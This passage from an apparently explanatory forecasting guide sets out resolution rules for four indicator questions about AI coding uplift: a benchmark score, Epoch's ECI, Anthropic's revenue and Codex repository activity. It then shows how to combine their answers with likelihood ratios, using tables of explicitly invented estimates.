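The 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from Anthropic's own comparison, so the forecaster should first record the best score published by Artificial Analysis. Later versions of the benchmark don't count, because the last version change affected models so unevenly that no single correction would be fair. The question is retired if an outside audit of a random sample finds more than 20% of the tasks broken, or if Artificial Analysis stops testing new models on this version. In either case, the judges decide whether the best public model would have reached 75% on the sound tasks.

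**Composite index.** Will any model with at least six component scores have a general ECI of 190 or more?

If Epoch AI changes the two anchor models' scores from 130 and 150, the threshold changes with them. If it stops publishing the index, the question is resolved using the last published values if they are less than three months old at the end of 2027. Otherwise, the judges extend the trend.

**Revenue.** Will Anthropic report revenue of at least $100 billion for the fourth quarter of 2027?

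This requires Anthropic's revenue to grow just over fourfold a year from $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The judges decide the question from the company's published accounts. If Anthropic changes how it counts sales through partners, they convert the figure to the 2026 method. Revenue from any large company that Anthropic acquires doesn't count.

A model counts for the benchmark and the index if its developer released it to the public by December 31, 2027 and the source published its result by March 31, 2028. Each benchmark task allows one attempt, though testers may average several runs. For all four indicators, corrections count until June 30, 2028, when somebody saves a copy of every source.

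Before opening the set, the writer should look for ways each question could resolve as yes without the change it is meant to detect, or as no despite that change. McCaslin and colleagues had their question writers do this. The Codex question could falsely resolve as yes if agents produce long changes nobody needs, or as no if engineers move their most ambitious work to private code.

### Reading the answers together

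Suppose the forecaster starts at 50% for the target question. The next table shows invented but reasonable estimates of how likely each indicator is to resolve as yes if uplift reaches 5x and if it doesn't. The last three columns follow from these estimates.

| Indicator | Chance of yes if uplift reaches 5x | Chance of yes if it doesn't | Forecast after a yes | Forecast after a no | Gain in variance |
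|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex repository | 70% | 25% | 74% | 29% | 0.051 |
| ECI | 75% | 40% | 65% | 29% | 0.031 |
| FrontierCode | 85% | 60% | 59% | 27% | 0.020 |
| Revenue | 60% | 35% | 63% | 38% | 0.016 |

FrontierCode has a low value because a yes is likely either way, though a no would be quite informative. An 85% threshold might be worth more if the score ceiling is high enough. Revenue is worth the least on its own, but it belongs in the set because faulty tests and contamination can't affect it directly.

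The forecaster can combine the answers by multiplying the odds by a ratio for each one. A yes on the Codex question multiplies them by 70 / 25 = 2.8, and a no by 30 / 75 = 0.4. This treats the four indicators' errors as unrelated, but FrontierCode and the ECI both use benchmark scores, so the most extreme figures below should be somewhat closer to 50%.

| Codex | FrontierCode | ECI | Revenue | Forecast | What to check first |
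|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 93% | Whether the Codex changes are useful |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 82% | Falling prices or a shortage of computing power |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | 40% | Gaming, or work that tests don't cover |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | 43% | Broken tasks, or a best model kept private |
| Yes | No | No | No | 21% | Long but unnecessary code, or a lenient grader |
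| No | No | No | No | 4% | Whether the best models are private |

The forecasts in the mixed rows are only starting points, because why the indicators conflict can matter more than how many resolve as yes. In the fourth row, for example, the Codex and revenue questions resolve as yes and both benchmark measures as no. If an audit then found that FrontierCode's ceiling was about 76%, even an excellent model would probably have missed the threshold, so FrontierCode's no would be almost worthless as evidence. Excluding it would raise the forecast from 43% to 67%.

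The opposite can happen in the third row. If maintainers review a sample of the best model's patches and reject many that pass the tests, the high benchmark scores deserve less weight. Dropping the FrontierCode yes lowers the forecast from 40% to 32%, and dropping the ECI yes as well lowers it to 20%. Before any results arrive, the forecaster should write down which findings would justify dropping an answer. Otherwise, the forecaster can too easily find a flaw in whichever indicator gave the unwelcome result.
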